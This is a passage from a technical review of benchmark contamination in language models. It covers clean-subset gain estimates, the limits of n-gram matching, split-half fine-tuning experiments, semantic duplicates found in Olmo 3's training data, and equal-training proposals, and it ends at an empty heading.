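Later work supports the idea that shared wording alone can raise this kind of score. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different web corpora and measured how closely each corpus's word frequencies matched those of a benchmark. Among their largest models, those trained on closer-matching corpora were more accurate on all eight benchmarks they plotted. C4, an older corpus, gave higher accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA than two newer and supposedly better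 ones, and its word frequencies were also the closest to those tests. The study compares corpora rather than questions, but it suggests that part of the gap between flagged and clean HellaSwag questions could come from familiar vocabulary.

### What long n-grams and minimum counts miss

Singh and colleagues tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly every benchmark, n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed items that appeared to help the model. On PIQA, ngram-match found some overlap in 67.9% of the questions at n = 8 but 33.8% at n = 10. With the longer n-grams, EPG for the largest Llama 1 model never rose much above 4 points, but it reached 10 or more under the best rule with n = 8.

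Requiring a string to occur several times in the training data had a similar effect. The team tried minimum counts of 5, 10, 20 and 100 because they expected a model to learn little from a single occurrence. Higher counts either made no difference or missed more of the apparently helpful items. One likely reason is that a phrase found 100 times in a corpus is often a common phrase, while a run of words found once may come from a copy of the question. Allowing mismatches, the main new feature of the Llama 2 rule, made hardly any difference, because it raised the overlap scores but left the items in nearly the same order.

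How far missed items pull EPG down depends on how much of the benchmark is contaminated. Let c again be the contaminated share of the benchmark, and let r be the fraction of contaminated items that the search finds. Assume that the two groups are equally difficult, that contamination doesn't help with unseen questions, and that the search flags nothing by mistake. Then

EPG = true inflation × r(1 − c)/(1 − rc)

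If 10% of a benchmark is contaminated and the search finds half of those items, EPG is about 47% of the true inflation. If 80% is contaminated and the search finds half, EPG is only 17% of the true inflation, because two thirds of the supposedly clean items are contaminated. If the 67.9% of PIQA questions that matched at n = 8 were all contaminated, and a developer found only the 33.8% that matched at n = 10, EPG would be about a quarter of the true inflation. So a result near zero is least reassuring for widely copied benchmarks, which most need checking.

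### Llama 3 chooses a threshold for each benchmark

Meta used this approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), a few months before the paper that describes the method in full. It searched for 8-gram overlaps and, for each benchmark, chose the threshold with the largest significant EPG across its three model sizes. Meta used that same threshold for all three models, whereas Singh and colleagues later recommended a separate threshold for each model.

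PIQA and HellaSwag had a high share of flagged items and a high estimated gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people typed into Google, the rule flagged 52% of the items, but the estimated gain was almost zero. Low thresholds flagged much of SQuAD and MATH, again without a gain. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even high thresholds flagged so many questions that Meta couldn't make a good estimate. Longest-match might have left more of MMLU-Pro unflagged. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, longest-match showed a significant gain on the original MMLU for all seven models, while the other rules showed one for only two or three.

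The 52% is the share of Natural Questions flagged at the threshold that gave the largest gain, not the share that leaked. A different threshold would have flagged a different share. The questions are short search queries, so an 8-token match may cover most of a question without including the answer. For example, someone may have posted the same common question on a forum and received no reply.

Even if the answers did leak, the gain could be small for two reasons. A large model may already have learned the fact from an encyclopedia, so training on the question adds little and the overall score is sound. Or the leaked questions may have improved its answers to the other questions too, for instance by teaching it to give short answers that suit the scoring, in which case the overall score is inflated.

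### A gap is not proof of contamination

ConTAM uses EPG to choose the matching rule and then reports the EPG that this rule produces. This is reasonable if gaps come only from contamination, but if easy questions can also cause them, the procedure will tend to select rules that find easy questions.

Singh and colleagues recognise this risk. They say the method is suitable only for comparing rules that could plausibly detect contamination, and they think it unlikely that a rule which merely finds easy questions would work across many benchmarks. There is some support for the second point, since longest-match did well on tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge, which have little in common. But text overlap and difficulty could be linked in many fields, because textbook problems and well-known facts are both widely copied and relatively easy. The calculation cannot distinguish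 the effect of that link from memorization.

Gains shared by both subsets can also lead the method to reject a perfect rule. Suppose training on 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items raises a model's score from 60% to 70% on both those items and the other 600. A rule that flags exactly those 400 gives an EPG of 0. Another rule flags 300 easy questions, on which the model scores 80%. The clean-subset score is then 460 out of 700, or 65.7%, and EPG is 4.3 points. ConTAM would choose the second rule and treat the first one's matches as false positives, although the true inflation is 10 points.

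A developer could check for unequal difficulty by giving the same two subsets to a model of similar ability that was never trained on the flagged questions. If this model also does better on the flagged questions, at least part of the gap is not due to memorization. Such a model is hard to find because most developers train on much the same web pages.

### Retraining without the flagged text

The most direct test is to delete the flagged text, train the model again and see whether its score falls. Jiang and colleagues did this with their small GPT-2 models, using rules similar to PaLM's and Llama 2's to flag the text, and found no consistent drop in benchmark scores. Because such models can benefit a little from leaked questions and answers, much of the deleted text was probably harmless.

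That result doesn't show that the rules are equally wrong about large models, which often seemed to gain more from the same matches. Singh and colleagues regard a full-scale retraining experiment as the natural way to check their estimates.

Llama 1 and Llama 3 both had large EPGs on HellaSwag, but the *DataComp-LM* retraining experiment makes it doubtful that memorized questions account for most of them.

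### The same comparison in 2026

Developers still publish clean-subset comparisons, but with new matching rules. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) presented a small model for robots and cars. They searched its pretraining data for 5-grams shared with benchmark items, gave rare words more weight, and scored overlap in the question and the answer separately. They also searched the data from a later training stage for questions with similar meaning. Removing the flagged items changed the scores on eight benchmarks by between −1.7 points (GSM8K) and +2.3 points (MBPP). The team concluded that contamination had limited impact.

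The GSM8K figure is hard to interpret because the results table lists the scores before and after removal but not how many items were removed. EPG is the share of questions flagged multiplied by the difference between the model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions. A drop of 1.7 points therefore means that the model scored 34 points higher on the flagged questions if 5% of GSM8K was flagged, but only 3.4 points higher if half was flagged.

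*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports much larger changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained several existing models further to reason in Greek, then found that 175 of the 450 questions in their logic test shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems, ProofWriter, and the script that checked other sources for contamination had skipped this one. Removing the 175 questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. They took this unevenness as a sign that some models had memorized more than others.

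The range is weak evidence of how much each model memorized, although memorization is a natural suspicion when the test and the training data share a source. A program generates ProofWriter's problems from a limited set of sentence patterns, so two different problems can easily share 13 words. The models' scores on this kind of question were also unstable. Repeating one training run with only the random seed changed lowered the logic score from 56.2 to 35.6. Models that vary this much could respond differently to the removal because they handle the harder questions differently, even if they memorized the same problems.

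Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied the search to the full pool, removed 782 problems and kept 544 as their logic test. None of the released models beat the model it was built from on this test, though many answers were marked wrong because of their format. The 544 problems share no 13-word run with the training data, but they come from the same generator as the problems the models were trained on. If training on those problems helped, it would have raised the scores on the 544 too.

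## Training on half a benchmark raises scores on the other half

Removing the overlapping problems from the Greek logic test did not show whether training on part of a benchmark raises scores on the rest. Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich had already tested this in a paper first posted in February 2024. They trained models on a random half of a benchmark, tested them on both halves, and compared them with models trained on neither half.

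### The experiment

The team used five fairly small models (up to about 8 billion parameters): Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's Phi-2, Phi-3-small and Phi-3.5-mini. The benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), seven of MMLU's 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

The team fine-tuned each model, which means briefly training an existing model further, on a set of 25,000 examples. The set included half of a benchmark's questions with their answers, either once or five times. The rest came from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The benchmark made up about 2% of the training set with one copy and 10% with five. Half of all four benchmarks together would have made up over 8% with one copy, so each run must have included only one benchmark. A gain on the untouched half of GSM8K therefore comes from training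 on the other half, not from training on ARC.

The reference models had the same fine-tuning without the benchmark questions, so their scores show how a model would have done without them, which a developer usually can't know. Llama-3.1-8B may have already seen some GSM8K problems in its original training, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added exposure.

The team knew exactly which items it had added, and random halves should be about equally difficult. Two of EPG's three assumptions therefore hold almost by design, so any large error must come from the third, that training on some items does not raise scores on the others.

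Averaged over the four benchmarks, one exposure raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 55.07% to 76.56% on the trained half and from 53.76% to 63.57% on the untouched half. The two halves count equally, so the score on the whole benchmark rose from 54.4% to 70.1%, a true inflation of about 15.7 points. A developer with no reference model would see only the 70.1% and the clean-subset score of 63.6%, and would report an EPG of about 6.5 points.

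The missing 9.2 points come almost entirely from the 9.8-point gain on the untouched half. The rest is due to the trained half being slightly easier by chance. The reference model scored 1.3 points higher on it, which moved EPG about 0.7 points closer to the true value.

EPG also underestimated inflation for the other four models. After one exposure, their true inflation was between 15 and 20 points, while their EPG was between 2.6 and 10.3. Phi-3.5-mini had the lowest EPG, which a developer could easily have called negligible, but its true inflation was about 16 points.

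The 95% margins of error on these average scores are about 2 points either way. They account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs, so the pattern across all five models is more reliable than the exact figures for each one.

### Different benchmarks, different errors

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after one exposure, with accuracies in percent and the last two columns in points:

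| Benchmark | Trained half | Untouched half | EPG | True inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.4 → 53.2 | 38.0 → 51.5 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| MMLU (seven subjects) | 62.9 → 82.6 | 59.3 → 59.3 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.6 → 92.6 | 71.1 → 77.3 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.4 → 77.9 | 46.7 → 66.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 |

On GSM8K, the model scored almost the same on the problems it had trained on and the ones it hadn't. A clean-subset report would have shown an effect of less than a point, although contamination had raised the score by 16 points.

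On MMLU, the score on the untouched half didn't change. Here EPG is slightly too high, because the trained half happened to be easier. So training on part of a benchmark doesn't always raise scores on the rest, and a clean-subset score can be close to right. But the effect varies between models, even on MMLU. Phi-2 also gained nothing on the untouched half, while Phi-3-small gained 14 points and Phi-3.5-mini gained 19. A developer who has only the contaminated model can't tell whether training raised its score on the untouched half.

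Repeated training raised accuracy further only on the trained half. Averaged across the five models, accuracy on that half rose by 22 points after one exposure and 36 after five. Accuracy on the other half rose by 11.5 points after one exposure and 9.4 after five.

The drop in average lift from 11.5 to 9.4 points comes from one failed run. After five exposures to half of ARC, Phi-3-small scored 25.95% on the other half, about what guessing among four options would give, while its reference model scored 71.65%. Without Phi-3-small, the average lift is 10.8 points after one exposure and 10.9 after five. The first exposure apparently taught the models whatever helped them with new questions, and later exposures mostly added memorization.

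This also means that a larger EPG doesn't show that the method is missing less inflation. For Llama-3.1-8B, five exposures raised EPG from 6.5 to 14.7 points and the true inflation from 15.7 to 23.6. EPG rose with the extra memorization, but it was still about 9 points too low.

### High doses, late in training

An accidental leak would usually be much smaller than half a benchmark in a set of 25,000 examples. In an appendix, Dekoninck and colleagues report a run, on only Phi-2, that included 5% of each benchmark once, or about 0.2% of the training set. Accuracy on the untouched 95% clearly improved only on ARC, from 58.0% to 63.7%. It barely changed on GSM8K (24.9% to 25.3%), stayed at 43.6% on MMLU and fell slightly on TruthfulQA (42.9% to 41.0%).

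Training on 5% of ARC-Challenge, about 60 questions, raised accuracy on those questions from 50.8% to 74.6%. EPG is 5% of the remaining gap between these questions and the rest, or about 0.5 points. The true inflation is about 6.6 points, nearly all of it on questions that the model never saw. EPG must be small when few items leak, even if accuracy on the other items rises a lot.

In the main experiment, training on about 590 ARC questions raised Phi-2's score on the untouched ones by 5.8 points. Training on only 60 raised it by 5.7. On GSM8K, training on half the benchmark raised the score by 15 points, but training on 5% raised it hardly at all. Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, which is too wide for a precise comparison, but the number of examples needed seems to differ a lot between benchmarks.

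Even 0.2% is a very large share for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Half of GSM8K is about 660 problems. If each problem and its solution take 200 tokens, that makes 132,000 tokens, or about one in every 7.6 million in a trillion-token corpus. In the ETH training set, half of GSM8K made up one example in 38. The models were also tested right after fine-tuning, before further training could reduce the effect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found no consistent inflation from five copies of a test set in pretraining data alone.

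So the 10-point lift is more relevant to the last stages of training, where datasets are smaller and many examples are already questions with answers. It doesn't estimate the effect of benchmark questions scattered through a web crawl. The experiment still refutes the general assumption that unseen items are unaffected, so a developer who relies on it needs some evidence that it holds for the model in question.

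### A hundred steps on HellaSwag

Google had seen a similar effect in models it was about to release. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, describes fine-tuning them for an additional hundred steps on website extracts. These extracts corresponded to HellaSwag's training set and had not been in the pretraining data. On the separate validation set, Gemini Pro then scored 89.6% and Gemini Ultra 96.0%.

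The exact increase is unknown because Google measured these scores with one solved example in the prompt, while its main results, 84.7% for Pro and 87.8% for Ultra, used ten. But the change was large enough to reverse a ranking. Ultra was 7.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4 in the main results and 3.7 points ahead after the hundred steps, when both models had one example in the prompt.

The extracts matched questions outside the validation set, so a clean-subset analysis of that set might have found little to remove. Google concluded that HellaSwag results are sensitive to the composition of the pretraining data. This fits the earlier results on WikiHow questions and on retraining without the overlapping examples. Having seen similar text seems to help a model more on this benchmark than having seen the particular question.

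### What carries over to unseen questions

The simplest explanation is that training on a few hundred items teaches the model to answer in a format that the marking handles correctly. To mark GSM8K, the ETH team took the last number in a model's response, so a model that solved the problem and then added a remark containing another number would have lost the point. For MMLU and ARC, the team let the model answer freely and picked the option whose wording overlapped most with the response, so a long answer that discussed several options could match the wrong one.

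This would explain Phi-3.5-mini's 19-point gain on the untouched half of MMLU. It had trained on about 500 questions from subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and abstract algebra, and it seems unlikely to have learned the answers to so many of the other questions from those.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found more direct evidence for the role of format. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, adjusting for the amount of computing used in pretraining. The usual way to score ARC and HellaSwag is to check which answer's text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options. Older and newer models did about equally well when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than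 the older ones by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they scored MMLU without showing the options, the newer models' advantage of about 7 points nearly disappeared. The questions and the knowledge needed to answer them had not changed, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though. The ETH team scored TruthfulQA by comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, so tidier responses could do little to raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 19.5 points on the half it hadn't trained on. In both halves, the tempting answer is often a popular error. After training on 400 questions, a model could learn to favour whichever answer contradicts the popular belief, without knowing any more facts. Not every model improved, however. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 60.0% to 46.7% on the untouched half, and it also got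 worse on the half it had trained on.

Items may also share source material, which can put samples from the same source in both the training data and the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found this to be one of the most common kinds of leakage. For instance, if half of the questions on a DROP passage leak, the model has also read the passage for the other half. Most questions in the four ETH benchmarks stand alone, so shared sources probably explain little of the rise in scores there. They could matter much more for benchmarks built from a few documents or software projects.

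Finally, models may learn something useful about the subject. GSM8K's answers include worked solutions, and a model could learn better habits from them, such as writing out intermediate steps. The ETH experiment can't distinguish this from learning the format. The transfer also doesn't depend on the original wording, since *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports gains on unseen items after training on semantic duplicates of other items.

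Another split-half experiment shows how much of a gain both halves can share. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained models on 250 of the 500 problems in MATH500, a subset of MATH. They provided the answer to only one problem. For each of the others, each model produced 32 responses, and the training rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. The models couldn't memorize the correct answers to these problems because they never received them.

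After this training, the models scored almost as well on the 250 held-out problems as on the 250 they had practised on. In a related test on MATH500, training on the single solved problem raised one small model's score, and the voting stage raised it further. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so the first gain probably came from format and from using abilities the model already had. If a developer treated the 250 practised problems as contaminated, EPG would be close to zero however much the practice had helped.

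### Whether the lift is unfair

Many developers would reply that models are supposed to learn from examples and apply what they learn to new questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 63.57% of the untouched questions right without remembering them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend much of this practice. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, and say it is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data or rewrite documents as questions. Others choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further by ranking pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the best matches scored only about 0.5 on a scale where identical text would score 1, so they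 were far from copies of the test.

By this definition, the ETH training was illegitimate, since it used test questions. But the gain on the untouched half is harder to call cheating, because the models could probably have learned the same thing from permitted data. GSM8K comes with a training set of about 7,500 problems that developers may use, and training a model on 660 of them would probably raise its test score by about as much as the ETH models gained on the untouched half.

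Models differ in how well they have been prepared for a benchmark, and this can affect scores more than the differences people want to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining, newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 on the same material (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K), both gaps shrank to half a point.

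They also recreated the gap by giving only some copies of the older models this training, which put those copies 9 points ahead of the others on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Further training for both groups removed the advantage. This makes it likely, though not certain, that much of the newer models' apparent progress came from practice with the task.

The lettered-options experiment is also the best argument against treating the whole gain as real ability. If newer models knew more science, they should have been ahead on ARC in either format. A gain that disappears when the question's format changes does little for users who don't write in the benchmark's format.

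However, an unprepared model's score can also be misleading. Wang and Heckel tested Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. It scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, before their training and 42.3% after. The first score is a poor measure of what the model knew. Llama-3.1-8B's uncontaminated reference score of 53.76% in the ETH experiment may likewise understate its ability, and 63.57% may be closer to the truth.

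Models can be compared as long as they are equally prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. The researchers likewise propose fine-tuning every language model on the same task data before comparing them. This was normal in the 2010s, when benchmarks came with a training set that all the competing models used.

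*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested the proposal on 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that rankings became much more consistent across benchmarks. The proposal may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats benchmarks as a game between developers and proves that current ones have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. With equal training before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality.

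The method gives unstable scores and is slow. Wang and Heckel found that one small model's score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points with the choice of fine-tuning data, even with the same number of examples. Fine-tuning and testing another small model on GSM8K took about 32 times as long as testing alone. Their own method, which uses one solved problem and majority votes, took 6.6 times as long and was far more stable, but it doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness.

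The extra training also changes what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a model's potential after adaptation, and still recommend direct testing for people who want to know how a model performs as released. Some differences between models remain after the extra training, and those are more likely to reflect real skill. When Wang and Heckel applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several fine-tuned versions of it, the fine-tuned versions' average lead of 27 points almost disappeared. But one version, trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

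Equal training doesn't remove memorized answers. If the contaminated Llama-3.1-8B and its reference model were both fine-tuned on thousands of other GSM8K problems, their scores on the untouched half should move closer together, but the contaminated model could still reproduce memorized answers from the half it was contaminated with. The two methods are therefore complementary, because scoring only the clean subset excludes the memorized items and equal training reduces the contaminated model's remaining advantage on the rest. To combine them, an evaluator would need the list of contaminated items and the ability to fine-tune every model in the comparison.

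## Olmo 3: equivalent items that text matching does not find

Developers have mostly looked for contaminated items by searching for wording shared with the training data, so their lists can omit items that appear there in rephrased form. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite test questions until a check for shared n-grams no longer flagged them, then trained Llama 2 13B on the rewritten questions. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K.

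The team had rewritten the questions to evade detection, and a 10-gram search caught none of them, as expected. Their search of ordinary training data is more informative. They found reworded HumanEval problems in samples of three pretraining datasets, covering between 8.5% and 18.9% of the benchmark. They also found 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated.

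### Olmo's filter

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes both its models and their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter called decon, which checks n-grams at regular intervals in each training document. When one matches a benchmark, decon counts the neighbouring n-grams on both sides that also match, and deletes the document if there are enough. The team applied it to the data for midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data that follows the main pretraining, and for the long-document stage after that. They did not filter the main pretraining data because memorization seems to be strongest near the end of training.

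The Olmo team also ran midtraining on the unfiltered data to see what the filter changed. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics test were substantially higher with the contamination left in. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the filtered data did better on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test questions.

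The filter removed data that matched any part of a benchmark, including more than 60,000 of DROP's official training examples. The team points out that even the clear drops in score may therefore reflect less practice on similar questions as well as less memorization.

### Searching by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (first posted in February 2026 and later revised), Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which a filter like this may miss. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct.

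The team first used embeddings to compare each test item with roughly 350 million pieces of text. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Cosine similarity alone is a poor test of whether two items are equivalent. Fewer than 1% of the pairs the team examined were duplicates when their similarity was below 0.35, compared with between 60% and 85% when it was above 0.8. A filter that deleted everything above a fixed similarity would therefore remove a lot of harmless text or miss many duplicates, depending on the threshold.

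The second step used an AI judge. For each test item, the team drew 100 pairs from the closest 0.1% of matches in each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled pairs, and the team trained two smaller models on its labels. A pair counted as a duplicate if the tasks were the same or if the training task included the test task as a special case, but not if the training task covered only part of the test task.

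One example comes from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The test item is to write a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", that is, to turn a list containing other lists into one plain list. In a training example, the task is to write a function that takes a nested list of integers and returns them all in a flat list. The longest run of words the two tasks share is "write a function". The code differs too, because the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the training solution calls itself on each inner list. A model that has learned one task can do the other, but no sensible n-gram rule would match them.

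### How often the judge is wrong

The team checked the Gemini judge against pairs sorted by hand, running it 10 times on each. On MBPP, it accepted 96.5% of the pairs that stated the same task in different words and 83.5% of those in which the training task included the test task. On CodeForces, a collection of competition programming problems, it accepted every reworded problem but missed 30% of the special cases. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs on MBPP and none on CodeForces.

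Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their estimates are, if anything, too low. That is reasonable for the share of *pairs* that are duplicates, but less so for the share of *test items* that have at least one duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs and checks 100 of them for an item, the chance of at least one false duplicate is about 99%. The 4.5% is rough, since it comes from repeated labels on only 20 unrelated pairs. Still, one accepted pair among hundreds isn't enough to safely count an item as contaminated.

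### Every MBPP item and three quarters of CodeForces

The search found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP's test set and for about 76% of the CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is fairly robust to false positives, because the closest matches alone gave duplicates for 90% of the items. For CodeForces, the closest matches gave duplicates for only 28% of the problems, and the figure rose as the judge checked more pairs. But the judge made no mistakes on unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-sorted sample.

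What counts as a duplicate matters more than the judge's errors. Another model sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

| Relation of training item to test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
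| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Few people would dispute that the items in the first rows are equivalent. One CodeForces problem has Alice and Bob taking turns to eat cakes, and the training data contain the same game with the same numerical limits and reworded rules. At the other end of the table is an MBPP item about the difference between the number of 0s and 1s in part of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same well-known method solves both, but a programmer first has to see that each 0 can be treated as +1 and each 1 as −1, which is arguably the skill a programming test should reward.

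Some duplicates wouldn't help a model much. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the match is a line of C-style code that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing those two whole numbers gives 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. The judge's instructions for MBPP were to ignore solutions and compare only the tasks. For one CodeForces problem about splitting strings, the training data contain the problem with a program that tries every substring. The longest allowed input has about 20 billion substrings, so the program could not finish in any reasonable time.

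The 76% is therefore a high-end estimate of how much of CodeForces leaked in the usual sense. It also doesn't measure how much the duplicates raised Olmo's score. Finding that out would require training the model without them.

### What this does to a clean subset

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Olmo's filter is not unusual. They reviewed the decontamination methods in nine model reports, and only Google's report for Gemini 2.5 mentioned matching by meaning, without giving details.

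A developer who sorts a benchmark with the same kind of search will put most of these items in the clean subset. Of the 468 CodeForces problems in the test set, about 356 (76%) have an equivalent in the training data. An item with several duplicates has several chances to match, so suppose the search flags a third of the 356, or about 119, which is generous. The clean subset then has 349 problems, and 237 of them, about two thirds, have an equivalent in the training data.

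The earlier formula for missed items gives EPG as true inflation × r(1 − c)/(1 − rc). With c = 0.76 and r = 1/3, EPG is only about 11% of the true inflation. On MBPP, if every item really has an equivalent, c is 1 and EPG is 0 however much the equivalents helped, as long as the search misses some of them. The formula assumes that all duplicates help equally. The sphere example shows they don't, but a text search can't distinguish useful duplicates from useless ones either.

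Some developers have begun to respond. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a version of Olmo's filter adapted for a new family of open models. It reports contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any of its data sources, but acknowledges that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found". The low rate therefore applies only to contamination that preserves the wording.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stricter process for the last stages of training. It shortlists candidate pairs by both shared n-grams and embeddings, then gives each pair to an AI judge. The developers tested the judge on more than 10,000 rewritten benchmark questions, mixed with a similar number of harmless ones on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the contaminated samples from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, and wrongly flagged one harmless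 question. In the real data, the process removed 20,671 samples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

That 6.0% is far below the 76% for CodeForces, but the two searches used different data, benchmarks and definitions. The Nemotron judge removed only severe cases. Yang and colleagues, the IronLLM team, were also stricter in their search by meaning, which excluded related examples written independently. Excluding those examples makes sense if contamination means copying, but it makes less sense for finding the counterfactual score, because a model can learn just as much from an independently written exercise as from a copied one.

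### Half a benchmark, rewritten

To see whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. This resembles the ETH experiment, but some runs used rewritten items instead of exact copies. The benchmarks were MBPP and two reasoning tests, MuSR's murder mysteries and ZebraLogic. The murder mysteries are long stories in which the model has to work out which of two suspects is the killer. ZebraLogic has grid puzzles, such as working out from clues who lives in which house.

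The team could rewrite MuSR thoroughly because a program builds each story from a tree of facts. They either kept the facts and had a model write a new story, or changed facts that didn't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the requests and had Claude Opus 4.5 write alternative solutions.

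These are the main results, as percentages of correct answers. The last column shows the score on a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability whose items the model did not train on. The controls were True Detective (mystery stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training | Trained half | Untouched half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
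| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten items | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

MuSR shows the most extreme shared gains so far. Scores on the untouched half rose by 20 points or more with either kind of training, and ended up level with scores on the trained half. For the model trained on exact copies, a clean-subset analysis with perfect labels would give an EPG of 0.3 points.

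Part of that rise may come from imitating a better reasoner rather than from seeing MuSR. Olmo was fine-tuned on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves about 92% of these mysteries. When the team instead used reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84%, Olmo reached about 82%, compared with 86% or 87%. The table compares the fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

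The team also tried training on the texts in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates, which left the score at 65% to 69%. This is weak evidence that only duplicates help, because even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40 and contained nothing like a MuSR problem. A better comparison would use new murder mysteries from the same program, with no counterpart in the test.

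On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy on the untouched half by 6.5 points, but training on rewritten puzzles gave no gain. Combining all three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. The team tentatively suggests that so many changes made the training puzzles and their accompanying reasoning too unlike the test. The result is hard to interpret because Olmo's training data already contained exact copies of about half of the benchmark. Still, it shows that training on what a judge might call a semantic duplicate does not always help the model.

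On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the items raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and hardly changed the score on the untouched half. Training on rewritten items raised the score on the untouched half by 7.2 points. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain could be partly chance.

### Narrow learning or broad learning

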